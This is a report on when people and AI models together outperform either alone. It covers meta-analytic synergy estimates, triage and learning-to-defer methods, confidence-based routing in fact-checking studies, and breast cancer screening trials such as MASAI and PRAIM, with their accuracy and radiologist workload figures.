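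The score for the AI alone can be just as uncertain when the AI is a language model. Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed ChatBench, the experiment with online workers that Kong and colleagues used. They found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, while Kong and colleagues found that they did slightly worse. The analyses differ mainly in the models' own accuracy, which Riedl and Weidmann put at 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, and Kong and colleagues put at 88.4% and 78.7%. This gap is more likely to come from how each model had to answer than from the different sets of answers the two analyses cover. Language models tend to do better when they can reason before choosing an option, and different sets of answers seem unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points for Llama.

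Riedl and Weidmann report "synergy" of 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, but these figures measure the improvement over the person alone, which is augmentation. They argue that people did more than copy the AI, partly because people also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. This suggests that a conversation can help in ways that a single piece of advice can't, but it doesn't show that the person and the AI together beat the AI at its best.

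### What the average means for one workflow

The confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07 is for the average effect over all the experiments. The effect in a new experiment is likely to fall within a much wider range, because the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between effects rather than chance.

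If those effects follow a normal distribution, about 42% are positive. This is close to the result for decision tasks scored by accuracy, where 140 of 315 effects (44%) were positive. A hospital that knows only that the average is negative therefore has little reason to assume that its own radiologists and model will do worse together.

By the same calculation, roughly three in ten effects are positive when the AI is better alone, and seven in ten when the person is. These odds apply to experiments like those in the review, all of which took place in laboratories or online. They don't show what would happen if a hospital replaced its model with one less accurate than its radiologists, because experiments with a weaker AI also differ from the others in their tasks and participants. A model's marginal value also depends on how much of its information the radiologists already have, as the theory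 of Amin and colleagues shows. To find out whether the combination does better, the hospital would need to test its own radiologists, its model, and the two together.

Comparing people, AI and the two combined also requires deciding which errors matter most. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* on the 2024 review, one referee objected that organizations often keep a person involved to prevent rare but disastrous errors, which an average score can miss. In software, even an error rate of 0.1% can be crippling. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this could justify keeping a person even if the AI is more accurate on average, and suggested scores that weight each error by how much harm it does.

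The break-even rule requires the number of errors avoided per case, which can't be calculated from *g* alone. A loss of two percentage points is a *g* of −0.2 if the standard deviation of participants' scores is 10 points, but −0.4 if it is 5 points.

These averages also don't measure how much work an arrangement saves. A few experiments scored people on speed, but finishing each case sooner doesn't reduce the number of cases a person has to judge. In nearly all the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision, so the model's coverage was usually zero. Two arrangements with the same *g* can require very different amounts of work. In the invented hospital, fusion took five times as many hours as deferral.

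## Letting the model decide some cases alone

In the invented hospital, deferral achieves synergy and also saves four fifths of the radiologist's reading time. Getting both benefits requires two things:

- On the cases that go to people, people are more accurate than the model would have been.
- On the cases the model keeps, the model is more accurate than people would have been.

In the hospital, the radiologist is right on 70% of the scans she reads, and the model would have been right on 60% of them. The model is right on 97.5% of the scans it decides alone, and she would have been right on 92.5% of them.

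A hospital can't tell from overall accuracy whether such a division exists. A model that is better than radiologists on average may still be worse on some scans, and the hospital has to find those scans before a radiologist reads them.

### Triage of eye photographs

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat the choice of which cases to automate as a problem separate from predicting the answers. They call it triage. Let *g*(*x*) be the model's expected error on case *x*, and let *f*(*x*, *n*) be the expected error when people spend *n* units of effort on it, such as *n* doctors each giving an opinion. The aim is to choose which cases the model decides, and how much effort each of the others gets, so as to minimize

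(sum of *g*(*x*) over the model's cases) + (sum of *f*(*x*, *n*<sub>*x*</sub>) over people's cases),

without exceeding a fixed total of human effort.

To simplify the problem, Raghu and colleagues divide the human effort evenly among the cases that people decide. If doctors have time for one reading per photograph and the model decides half of the photographs, doctors can read each of the others twice. The triage score of a case is then the expected human error minus the model's expected error, and the model decides the cases with the highest scores. If the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a blurred photograph and doctors would have a 35% chance, sending it to them makes an error more likely.

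The researchers tested this on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. The task was to decide from photographs of the back of the eye which patients needed to see a specialist. Several doctors had graded each photograph independently. A group had then discussed it and agreed on a diagnosis, which the researchers treated as correct. A neural network also made a decision about each photograph. Two smaller networks predicted whether doctors would disagree about a photograph and whether the main network's answer would differ from theirs. These predictions used only the photograph, so no doctor had to look at it first.

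Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the model about 4% of the time, while the best triage lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from the roughly 5% of photographs on which doctors were more accurate than the model. The rest came from giving the difficult photographs more readings.

This triage saved no work, because the doctors gave as many readings in total as they would have if they had read everything. As in the simulation by Fügener and colleagues, the effort that automation freed went into harder cases, but a clinic could choose to do fewer readings instead. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the photographs by predicted errors, the model made no mistakes on the top 44%. When they ranked them only by the model's own uncertainty, which requires no extra networks, it made no mistakes on the top 35%.

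If the model alone decided the 44% of photographs on which it made no mistakes, and a doctor read each of the others once, doctors would read 44% fewer photographs and the results would be at least as accurate as the doctors' alone. The results would also be more accurate than the model's alone if a single doctor made fewer mistakes than the model on the remaining photographs. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to see where the model's mistakes began, so a clinic that set its cutoff on old photographs should expect the model to make a few mistakes on new ones.

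The error-free group matters most to an organization that considers a model's mistake much worse than a doctor's. If the model makes no mistakes on a large group of cases, a higher penalty for its mistakes is no reason to have people decide those cases. The organization might still reject automation altogether if it compared only overall error rates.

Ranking photographs by the actual error rates of doctors and the model, which nobody would know in practice, gave much better results than ranking by predicted error rates. Raghu and colleagues therefore suggest that working on triage might help more than further improving the diagnoses.

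### Training the model to defer

Raghu and colleagues trained the model first and worked out the triage afterward. Another approach, called learning to defer, trains both together. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, describe a system with two parts. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector decides whether to use that prediction or ask a person. The training data are joint data: the inputs, the person's answer and the correct answer for each case. The system's error rate is

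P(the classifier decides and is wrong) + P(the rejector defers and the person is wrong).

Training adjusts the classifier and rejector to minimize this sum. Because the sum counts only errors, minimizing it means deferring to a person whenever that reduces expected errors even slightly. An organization can limit the workload with a coverage constraint, which requires the rejector to defer no more than a share β (beta) of cases. If β is 20%, the model's coverage is at least 80%. The organization can instead add a penalty for each deferral, which serves the same purpose as the cost of a human judgment in the break-even rule.

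Minimizing this error directly is hard. Mozannar and colleagues prove that no efficient method is guaranteed to find a linear classifier and a linear rejector that together do much better than guessing, even when a pair that makes no mistakes exists. The result holds unless NP = RP, a widely doubted conjecture about computation. Developers therefore minimize a smoother substitute. In the version Mozannar and colleagues propose, if the person got a training case wrong, the system can reduce its loss only by predicting the right answer. If the person got it right, the system can also reduce its loss by deferring.

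Training therefore does little to improve the classifier on cases that people already handle well, and the classifier may end up less accurate alone. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have had an operation. The radiologist knows about the operations, so she rarely mistakes a scar for disease. A simple model can't learn to read both kinds of scan well. The table shows how many scans each would get right.

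| Invented example | No operation (60 scans) | Earlier operation (40 scans) | Alone on all 100 | Radiologist reads the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 42 | 38 | 80 | – |
| Model trained for overall accuracy | 51 | 34 | 85 | 89 |
| Model trained to complement her | 57 | 20 | 77 | 95 |

The complementary model is eight points worse alone but makes the combination six points better. Coverage is 60% either way. Using this model is risky, though, because it is right on only half of the 40 scans, and the hospital would have to rely on its answers if the radiologist were away or the rejector failed to recognize those scans. The complementary AI that Hemmer and colleagues trained was also less accurate than an ordinary one across the full set of test pictures. As a compromise, Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding a term to the loss that rewards the classifier for being right on every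 case, including deferred ones.

In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) analyze when it is worth training the classifier and rejector together instead of in stages. In staged training, developers first train the classifier for overall accuracy and then fit a rejector to it. Whether joint training is worthwhile depends on how flexible the classifier is, measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a type of model can fit however those cases are labeled.

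For any type of classifier with VC dimension *d*, there is some set of cases and some person for which staged training raises the error rate by at least 1/(*d* + 1). That is about nine percentage points if *d* is 10, but only 0.1 points if it is 1,000. With well-chosen types of model, the increase is never more than the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. A flexible model can learn to read both kinds of scan in the example, so it doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy on one for the other. It may still need to defer to the radiologist, who may know something that isn't in the scan.

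Staged training also makes better use of scarce data, which is a good reason to use it for a large modern model. A hospital may have many scans with a known diagnosis but few that its own radiologists have read without help. The classifier can be trained on all the diagnosed scans, and only the rejector has to be trained on the radiologists' answers.

### Routing rules that save work and rules that don't

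A routing rule can save work only if it sometimes assigns a case to the model before a person has judged it. Many published rules don't do this. For example, a rule might compare the model's confidence with the person's and use the more confident answer. The person has to judge a case before her confidence in it can be known, so she has to judge every case. That makes the rule a kind of fusion, even though each final answer comes from only one of the two.

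The table includes four rules that *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compares, along with triage by predicted error.

| Rule | The model's answer stands if | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | its confidence reaches a cutoff | only cases below the cutoff |
| Predicted error | its predicted error is lower than the person's | only the other cases |
| Comparison | it is more confident than the person | every case |
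| Threshold, then comparison | its confidence reaches a cutoff or is higher than the person's | only cases below the cutoff |
| Two thresholds | its confidence reaches a cutoff, or the person's confidence doesn't exceed another | only cases below the model's cutoff |

Suppose the model's confidence reaches the cutoff on 8,000 of the invented hospital's 10,000 scans. With the threshold rule, the radiologist reads only the other 2,000, which takes 167 hours. With the comparison rule, she reads all 10,000, which takes 833 hours, even if the hospital ends up using her answer on only 500. Applying the threshold first and then the comparison also takes 167 hours, although some of her readings don't affect the decision because the model is more confident than she is.

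The comparison rule has the advantage of using the person's judgment of each case. But as Peng and colleagues proved, following the more confident party can be less accurate than either party alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. A threshold on the model's confidence can also fail. It identifies cases where the model is likely to be wrong, but people may find the same cases hard. Before choosing a cutoff, a hospital needs to know how accurate its radiologists are on the scans that would fall below it.

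The hospital also has to check the answers that the model gives alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) frames the problem as automating as much as possible while keeping the error rate among the released answers below a limit. Experts have to evaluate some of the AI's answers to establish that the error rate is below the limit, and the paper derives a minimum amount of human effort for the task.

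To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's answers are wrong, a hospital would have to check about 300 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes. If the limit is one in 1,000, which might still be too high for a model that clears mammograms alone, it would have to check about 3,000 and again find none. One round of checks can cover all the cases the model later decides, but the hospital has to repeat it when the model or the patients change.

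### Checking facts in AI answers

The threshold rule worked well in an experiment that Jain, Bridgers and colleagues report in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People and an AI judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Careful human raters had already established the correct label for each sentence.

The AI rater broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence, measured as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict, was fairly well calibrated.

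In the first wave, 475 online workers checked the sentences without the AI's help. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of several workers was right 80.6% of the time, still below the AI's 87.7%. The researchers then used the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and the workers' majority verdict elsewhere. This hybrid was right 89.3% of the time, significantly more often than the AI alone.

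Only 280 sentences went to people, so the AI's coverage was 85%. On those 280, the AI's accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, which gave about 30 more correct verdicts. This estimate of the gain is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cutoff on the same sentences they used to test it. However, the hybrid also beat the AI alone at a range of other cutoffs below 74%.

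Each sentence had an average of 5.5 ratings, so the hybrid used about 1,540 human ratings to avoid 30 errors. In a later wave, individual workers without help were right on 69.3% of the 280 sentences, so one rating per sentence would have avoided about 25 errors with 280 ratings. The extra 1,260 ratings avoid only about five more errors, which is worthwhile only if an error has very serious consequences.

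### Helping people with the cases they get

People who decide the deferred cases can still see information from the AI. This is risky because the AI is least reliable on these cases. Jain and colleagues compared an unassisted group with nine groups that saw different parts of this information, with about 72 workers in each group.

Showing workers the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, raised their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other form of help improved accuracy significantly. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, workers who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, but this difference wasn't significant.

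Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right. But it made workers significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because the workers ignored so much text.

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence, so they could again take a majority verdict. With these ratings, the hybrid reached 91.3%.

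| Arrangement | Share decided by the AI alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, majority verdict | 0% | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 100% | 87.7% |
| Hybrid, people without help | 85% | 89.3% |
| Hybrid, people who saw evidence | 85% | 91.3% |
| Hybrid, more practiced people without help | 85% | 90.3% |

Practice, as well as the evidence, may have contributed to the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. Many of the workers could have taken part in the earlier waves, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped them. In a final wave, individual workers without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate, though deferral still helped. A company using such a system would have to keep testing both the cutoff and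 the form of help as its staff improve.

### When confidence doesn't find the mistakes

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried a similar approach on a wider range of questions and gained almost nothing. They took 1,886 questions from nine existing collections that tested expert knowledge, fact-finding, understanding of long texts, and the ability to detect deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and reported its confidence. More than 420 online participants also answered, three to five per question.

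The researchers left out one collection on which the model was right 98.3% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and choose the cutoffs, and the other 952 for testing. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, the participants' majority answer on 49.9%, and the best hybrid on 69.3%. The hybrid's gain of 0.4 points over the model is about four questions, and the study was far too small to show whether it is real.

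There wasn't much to gain, since the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Someone who always knew whom to trust could have reached about 78% accuracy. These figures imply an error correlation of between 0.2 and 0.3, which isn't especially high. The 8.9% share was so small mainly because people were wrong about half the time. Even when the model was wrong, they were right on fewer than a third of the questions.

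The model's confidence could not be used to identify those questions either. It was about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception tasks it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the 122 low-confidence questions described earlier, the model got 37.7% right and people without help got 28.4%, so handing all these questions to people would have lowered accuracy. The same kind of rule worked in the experiment by Jain and colleagues because people were more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences.

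The two best rules were the pair of thresholds and the threshold followed by a comparison. Across all the hybrids, 93% to 99% of the final answers came from the model. Under the two best rules, the model's coverage is lower than its share of final answers, because people also answer some questions on which the rule then keeps the model's answer.

Two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions didn't raise the hybrid's accuracy any further. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers. In the second, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, passed a fifth of them to people, and assembled a final answer. Splitting helped on questions with independent parts, but not on deception. For example, given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model might produce smaller questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI was behaving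 suspiciously.

People seemed to notice different things from the model on the deception tasks. They tended to catch manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the model caught technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Xu and colleagues think a better signal than confidence, perhaps one based on the model's internal activity, could make use of this difference. Their participants were not experts, and experts might have more to add on the knowledge questions.

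### Choosing what to automate and what to show

If people get the uncertain cases, someone still has to decide whether to show them the model's prediction. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method for choosing both which cases to automate and what to show people on the rest. Two of them also worked on the experiment with 227 radiologists described earlier.

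Suppose a calibrated AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person who sees this probability classifies the statement correctly. The AI should decide alone whenever

max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*).

A person who used the AI's probability perfectly would never be less accurate than the AI, so automation improves accuracy only when people use the probability badly. An organization can estimate *V* by showing people the AI's probability on a range of cases and recording how often those people are right. It can then use *V* to predict how well other arrangements would do without testing each one.

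The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees. For example, if people see "70% likely" on every statement, they should do equally well on a group where the AI gave each statement a 70% chance and a group where it gave half the statements 50% and the other half 90%.

The researchers tested the method on statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, while participants could search the web. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, with the AI's probability shown for each one. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they had information that it lacked. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI alone. The best plan was to let the AI decide those statements and give people the rest, about 45% of the total.

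In the second stage, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The table also shows results for the AI alone. Human time is an average over all statements, including those the AI decides.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People see the AI's probability on every statement | 72.3% | 44.6 |
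| People see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI decides the clear statements, people the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| AI decides the clear statements, people the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20.0 |

Assisted decisions on every statement produced augmentation but not synergy, and saved little time. Deferral was more accurate than the AI alone and took less than half as much human time as assisted decisions. Each error it avoided relative to the AI alone took about 20 minutes of human time, whether or not people saw the AI's probability.

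Showing people the probability on the deferred statements added only 0.2 points, which wasn't significant. People learn little from a probability between 33% and 69%. An organization could therefore simplify its system by leaving the probability out, at least for a task like this one.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how accurate a formula could be if it combined participants' own probabilities with the AI's on every statement. It would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than deferral, but a person would have to judge every statement. At 44.6 seconds per statement, avoiding each additional error would take about 1.7 hours, and the small difference may not be real.

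The participants made poor use of the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. Correcting this would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI's evidence. The radiologists, by contrast, gave their own evidence about the right weight and the AI's far too little. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

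People also put in less effort when the AI seemed sure. They spent about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. This only modestly reduced the quality of their own evidence.

The method's predictions were within 1.6 points of the actual accuracy for the five arrangements. Its largest error was for people alone, who did better than it predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people. The method's assumption leaves this out.

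The researchers then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2026, without running a new experiment. With web access, Sol alone is right on 86.4% of the statements. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of them to people but would gain only 0.4 points, because people would be barely more accurate than Sol on most of those statements. Showing people Sol's probability on every statement and letting them decide would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model it comes from. Sol may also be more accurate than its score suggests, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers checked.

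## Breast cancer screening: accuracy and workload measured together

In breast cancer screening, researchers have measured both accuracy and human workload in the same studies, some with several hundred thousand women. Screening programs regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Only about six in every 1,000 scans lead to a diagnosis of cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on scans of healthy women.

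### Double reading

European programs normally use double reading, in which two radiologists read every scan. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the German process in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The two radiologists work independently, and if either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the program recalls the woman for further tests, which may include a biopsy.

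Double reading is a fusion of two human judgments. Replacing one of the two readers with an AI halves the number of human readings, though a person still sees every scan. A hospital where only one radiologist reads each scan could not save work this way.

| What the AI does | Human readings per scan | Coverage | Readings it could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps both readers, or adds a third reading | 2 | 0% | None |
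| Replaces the second reader | 1 | 0% | Up to half |
| Sorts scans into single or double reading | 1 or 2 | 0% | Up to half |
| Clears low-risk scans alone | 0 for the cleared scans | Share of scans cleared | More than half |

Synergy is possible with all four designs. Only the last design, deferral, saves work by letting the AI decide cases without a person. Replacing the second reader and sorting scans both save work by using one human opinion where the program previously used two. To prove synergy, a study has to show that the combination beats both the usual two radiologists and the AI alone.

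### Why the detection rate is not enough

Studies usually first report the detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. This rate leaves out false alarms and missed cancers, and a program could raise it just by recalling more women. The percentage of right answers is no better, since a program that cleared everyone would be right more than 99% of the time. Researchers therefore also measure sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity, the share of healthy women it clears.

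Measuring sensitivity requires a count of the cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues count interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Not all interval cancers are reading mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists who looked again at the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers found visible signs of cancer in only 37.

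An evaluation that leaves out interval cancers can make an AI look much better than it is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that, in Norwegian data, an AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found by screening but only 44.5% of interval cancers.

A higher detection rate can also come from overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. This is a particular concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

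### Tests on old scans

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated deferral with scans from the German program. In their design, the AI clears scans with a risk score below one threshold and flags those above a higher one. A radiologist decides on the scans in between.

They tested this on 2,793 scans with cancer and 80,058 normal ones from two screening sites that had not supplied any training data, and weighted the results to match the real share of scans with cancer.

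| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Deferral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI was less accurate than the radiologist overall but more accurate on the scans where its confidence was high. It correctly cleared 63% of scans, so the simulation shows both synergy and an automation benefit.

The study's comparison was with a single radiologist, though, not with double reading. The test included only cancers that the screening program had found, so double reading would detect all of them by definition. Vara, which makes the AI, funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

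CoDoC, a system from 2023, likewise uses an AI's confidence to choose between the AI's answer and a clinician's. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* describes CoDoC and tests a related approach on liver scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

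*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google AI on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up. The AI alone had higher sensitivity than the first of the two human readers (54.1% against 43.7%) but slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities are far below those in the German simulation, probably in large part because cancers that screening had missed were found during the long follow-up and included in the count.

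In a simulation, replacing the second reader with an AI cut reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%. These figures don't show whether the AI and one radiologist together would beat the AI alone.

Studies of old scans can't fully measure an AI's accuracy. If only the AI flags a scan, the woman will not have had further tests at the time, so nobody knows whether she had a detectable cancer. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD avoided this by sending women to the consensus conference if either a radiologist or the AI flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Two radiologists still read every scan during the study, so the saving in work was hypothetical.

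### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomized trial that began in 2021 at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. It assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or reading with an AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers and colleagues added the results on interval cancers in January 2026.

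The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score while reading. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to display these marks only after examining the scan themselves.

| Result | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
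| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Human readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |

The AI group had 29% more cancers found and 44% fewer readings than the double-reading group, with almost the same number of false alarms. A program switching from double reading therefore doesn't have to weigh extra accuracy against extra work, though it does have to pay for the AI. But even one reading per woman would have taken 53,043 readings, so a much larger saving would require leaving some scans unread.

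The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

Screening with the AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 all count as true positives when sensitivity is calculated, but some may reflect chance differences between the two groups of women. Others may be cancers that double reading would have found at a later round, or that would never have caused harm.

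The types of cancer found give some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Each group had three lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100, and these cancers tend to grow slowly.

If a missed cancer and a false alarm counted equally, the AI would have made almost no difference. Interval cancers and false alarms add up to 858 errors with double reading and 854 with the AI, so about 98.4% of decisions were right in both groups. The AI's benefit depends on the fact that finding a cancer matters much more than avoiding a false alarm.

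MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows augmentation with less human work but can't show synergy. The radiologists prevented many recalls that the AI's highest score might have prompted. The AI gave 7.2% of scans a score of 10, while the program recalled 2.1% of women. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans were in the roughly 1% with the highest risk. But an AI working alone could use a stricter cutoff, and the trial doesn't show how many cancers it would then find.

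### PRAIM in Germany

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger but not randomized. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan, so using AI did not reduce the number of readings. The 119 radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and a scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it.

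The AI labeled more than half of all scans "normal" before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans clear, the software showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. The safety net contributed to 204 cancer diagnoses that screening would otherwise have missed. Radiologists rejected about half of its warnings, and the study couldn't yet show how many of those rejections were mistakes.

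The adjustment made a large difference. Some radiologists used the AI software for scans labeled normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious scans. This put more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with the AI and 6.0 without it, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways and got similar results, but a randomized trial like MASAI doesn't depend on such a correction.

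More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The study has not yet reported interval cancers, so the effect of AI support on sensitivity is unknown. It also couldn't test the AI alone, because the AI did not classify the roughly 40% of scans that were neither clearly normal nor highly suspicious. Like MASAI, PRAIM showed augmentation but did not establish synergy.

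### Leaving scans unread

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans the AI labeled normal. The screening program would have needed 56.7% fewer readings. Compared with ordinary double reading, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher and the recall rate 15% lower.

In the AI group, radiologists read 154,891 scans that the AI had labeled normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. Without these readings, the program would have missed those cancers, about 1.2% of all those found in the group, but spared nearly 1,900 women an unnecessary recall.

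The average reading of a normal-labeled scan took 39 seconds. At that speed, reading all of these scans twice takes about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each cancer found. At the invented hospital's rate of $60 an hour, that is about $10,000 per cancer, not counting the cost of conferences and recalls. A program with enough radiologists might reasonably pay this, but one with a shortage might help more patients by using the time for other work.

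The real loss could be larger than 20 cancers because the AI's "normal" label may have made radiologists look less carefully. In the comparison group, radiologists working without the AI software found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had classified as normal, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. At the higher rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers in these scans instead of 20. The numbers are small, and the radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI, so the difference may have another cause. But if the label does make radiologists less careful, that also weakens the case for having them check these scans.

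Radiologists might also read the remaining scans differently, though Eisemann and colleagues' calculation assumes they wouldn't. In PRAIM's AI group, cancer was about two and a half times as common among the scans not labeled normal as among all scans. MASAI's designers showed radiologists the risk scores partly because they expected people to miss fewer cancers when they know cancer is more common. Radiologists who know this might also raise more false alarms.

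A program that leaves scans unread also needs another way to notice when its AI gets worse. When the Google AI was trialled at 12 NHS sites, the scans differed enough from earlier ones that its threshold needed adjusting. If nobody reads the cleared scans, a bad threshold may show up only as interval cancers months or years later. Radiologists could check a random sample of the cleared scans, but at the rates in PRAIM, they could find only one or two cancers in 10,000 scans.

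The share of scans that an AI can safely clear also varies widely. The review *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which AI systems correctly identified between 17% and 91% of normal mammograms. A screening program can't assume that PRAIM's figure of 57% would apply to its own AI and patients.

Letting AI clear scans alone also requires deciding who is responsible for a missed cancer. With double reading, at least two radiologists have judged the scan. If the AI cleared it alone, responsibility might fall on the screening program, the hospital or the company that made the AI. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading can replace double reading, after the risks, benefits and legal implications have been assessed.

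### Britain's EDITH trial

A British trial called EDITH is now comparing two of the designs directly. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), about 30 screening centers will enroll 660,000 women. Each day's clinic will be randomly assigned to one of three arrangements: ordinary double reading, an AI in place of the second reader, or an AI that sorts scans into single and double reading. At least one person will read every scan, so the trial won't test designs that leave some scans to the AI alone.

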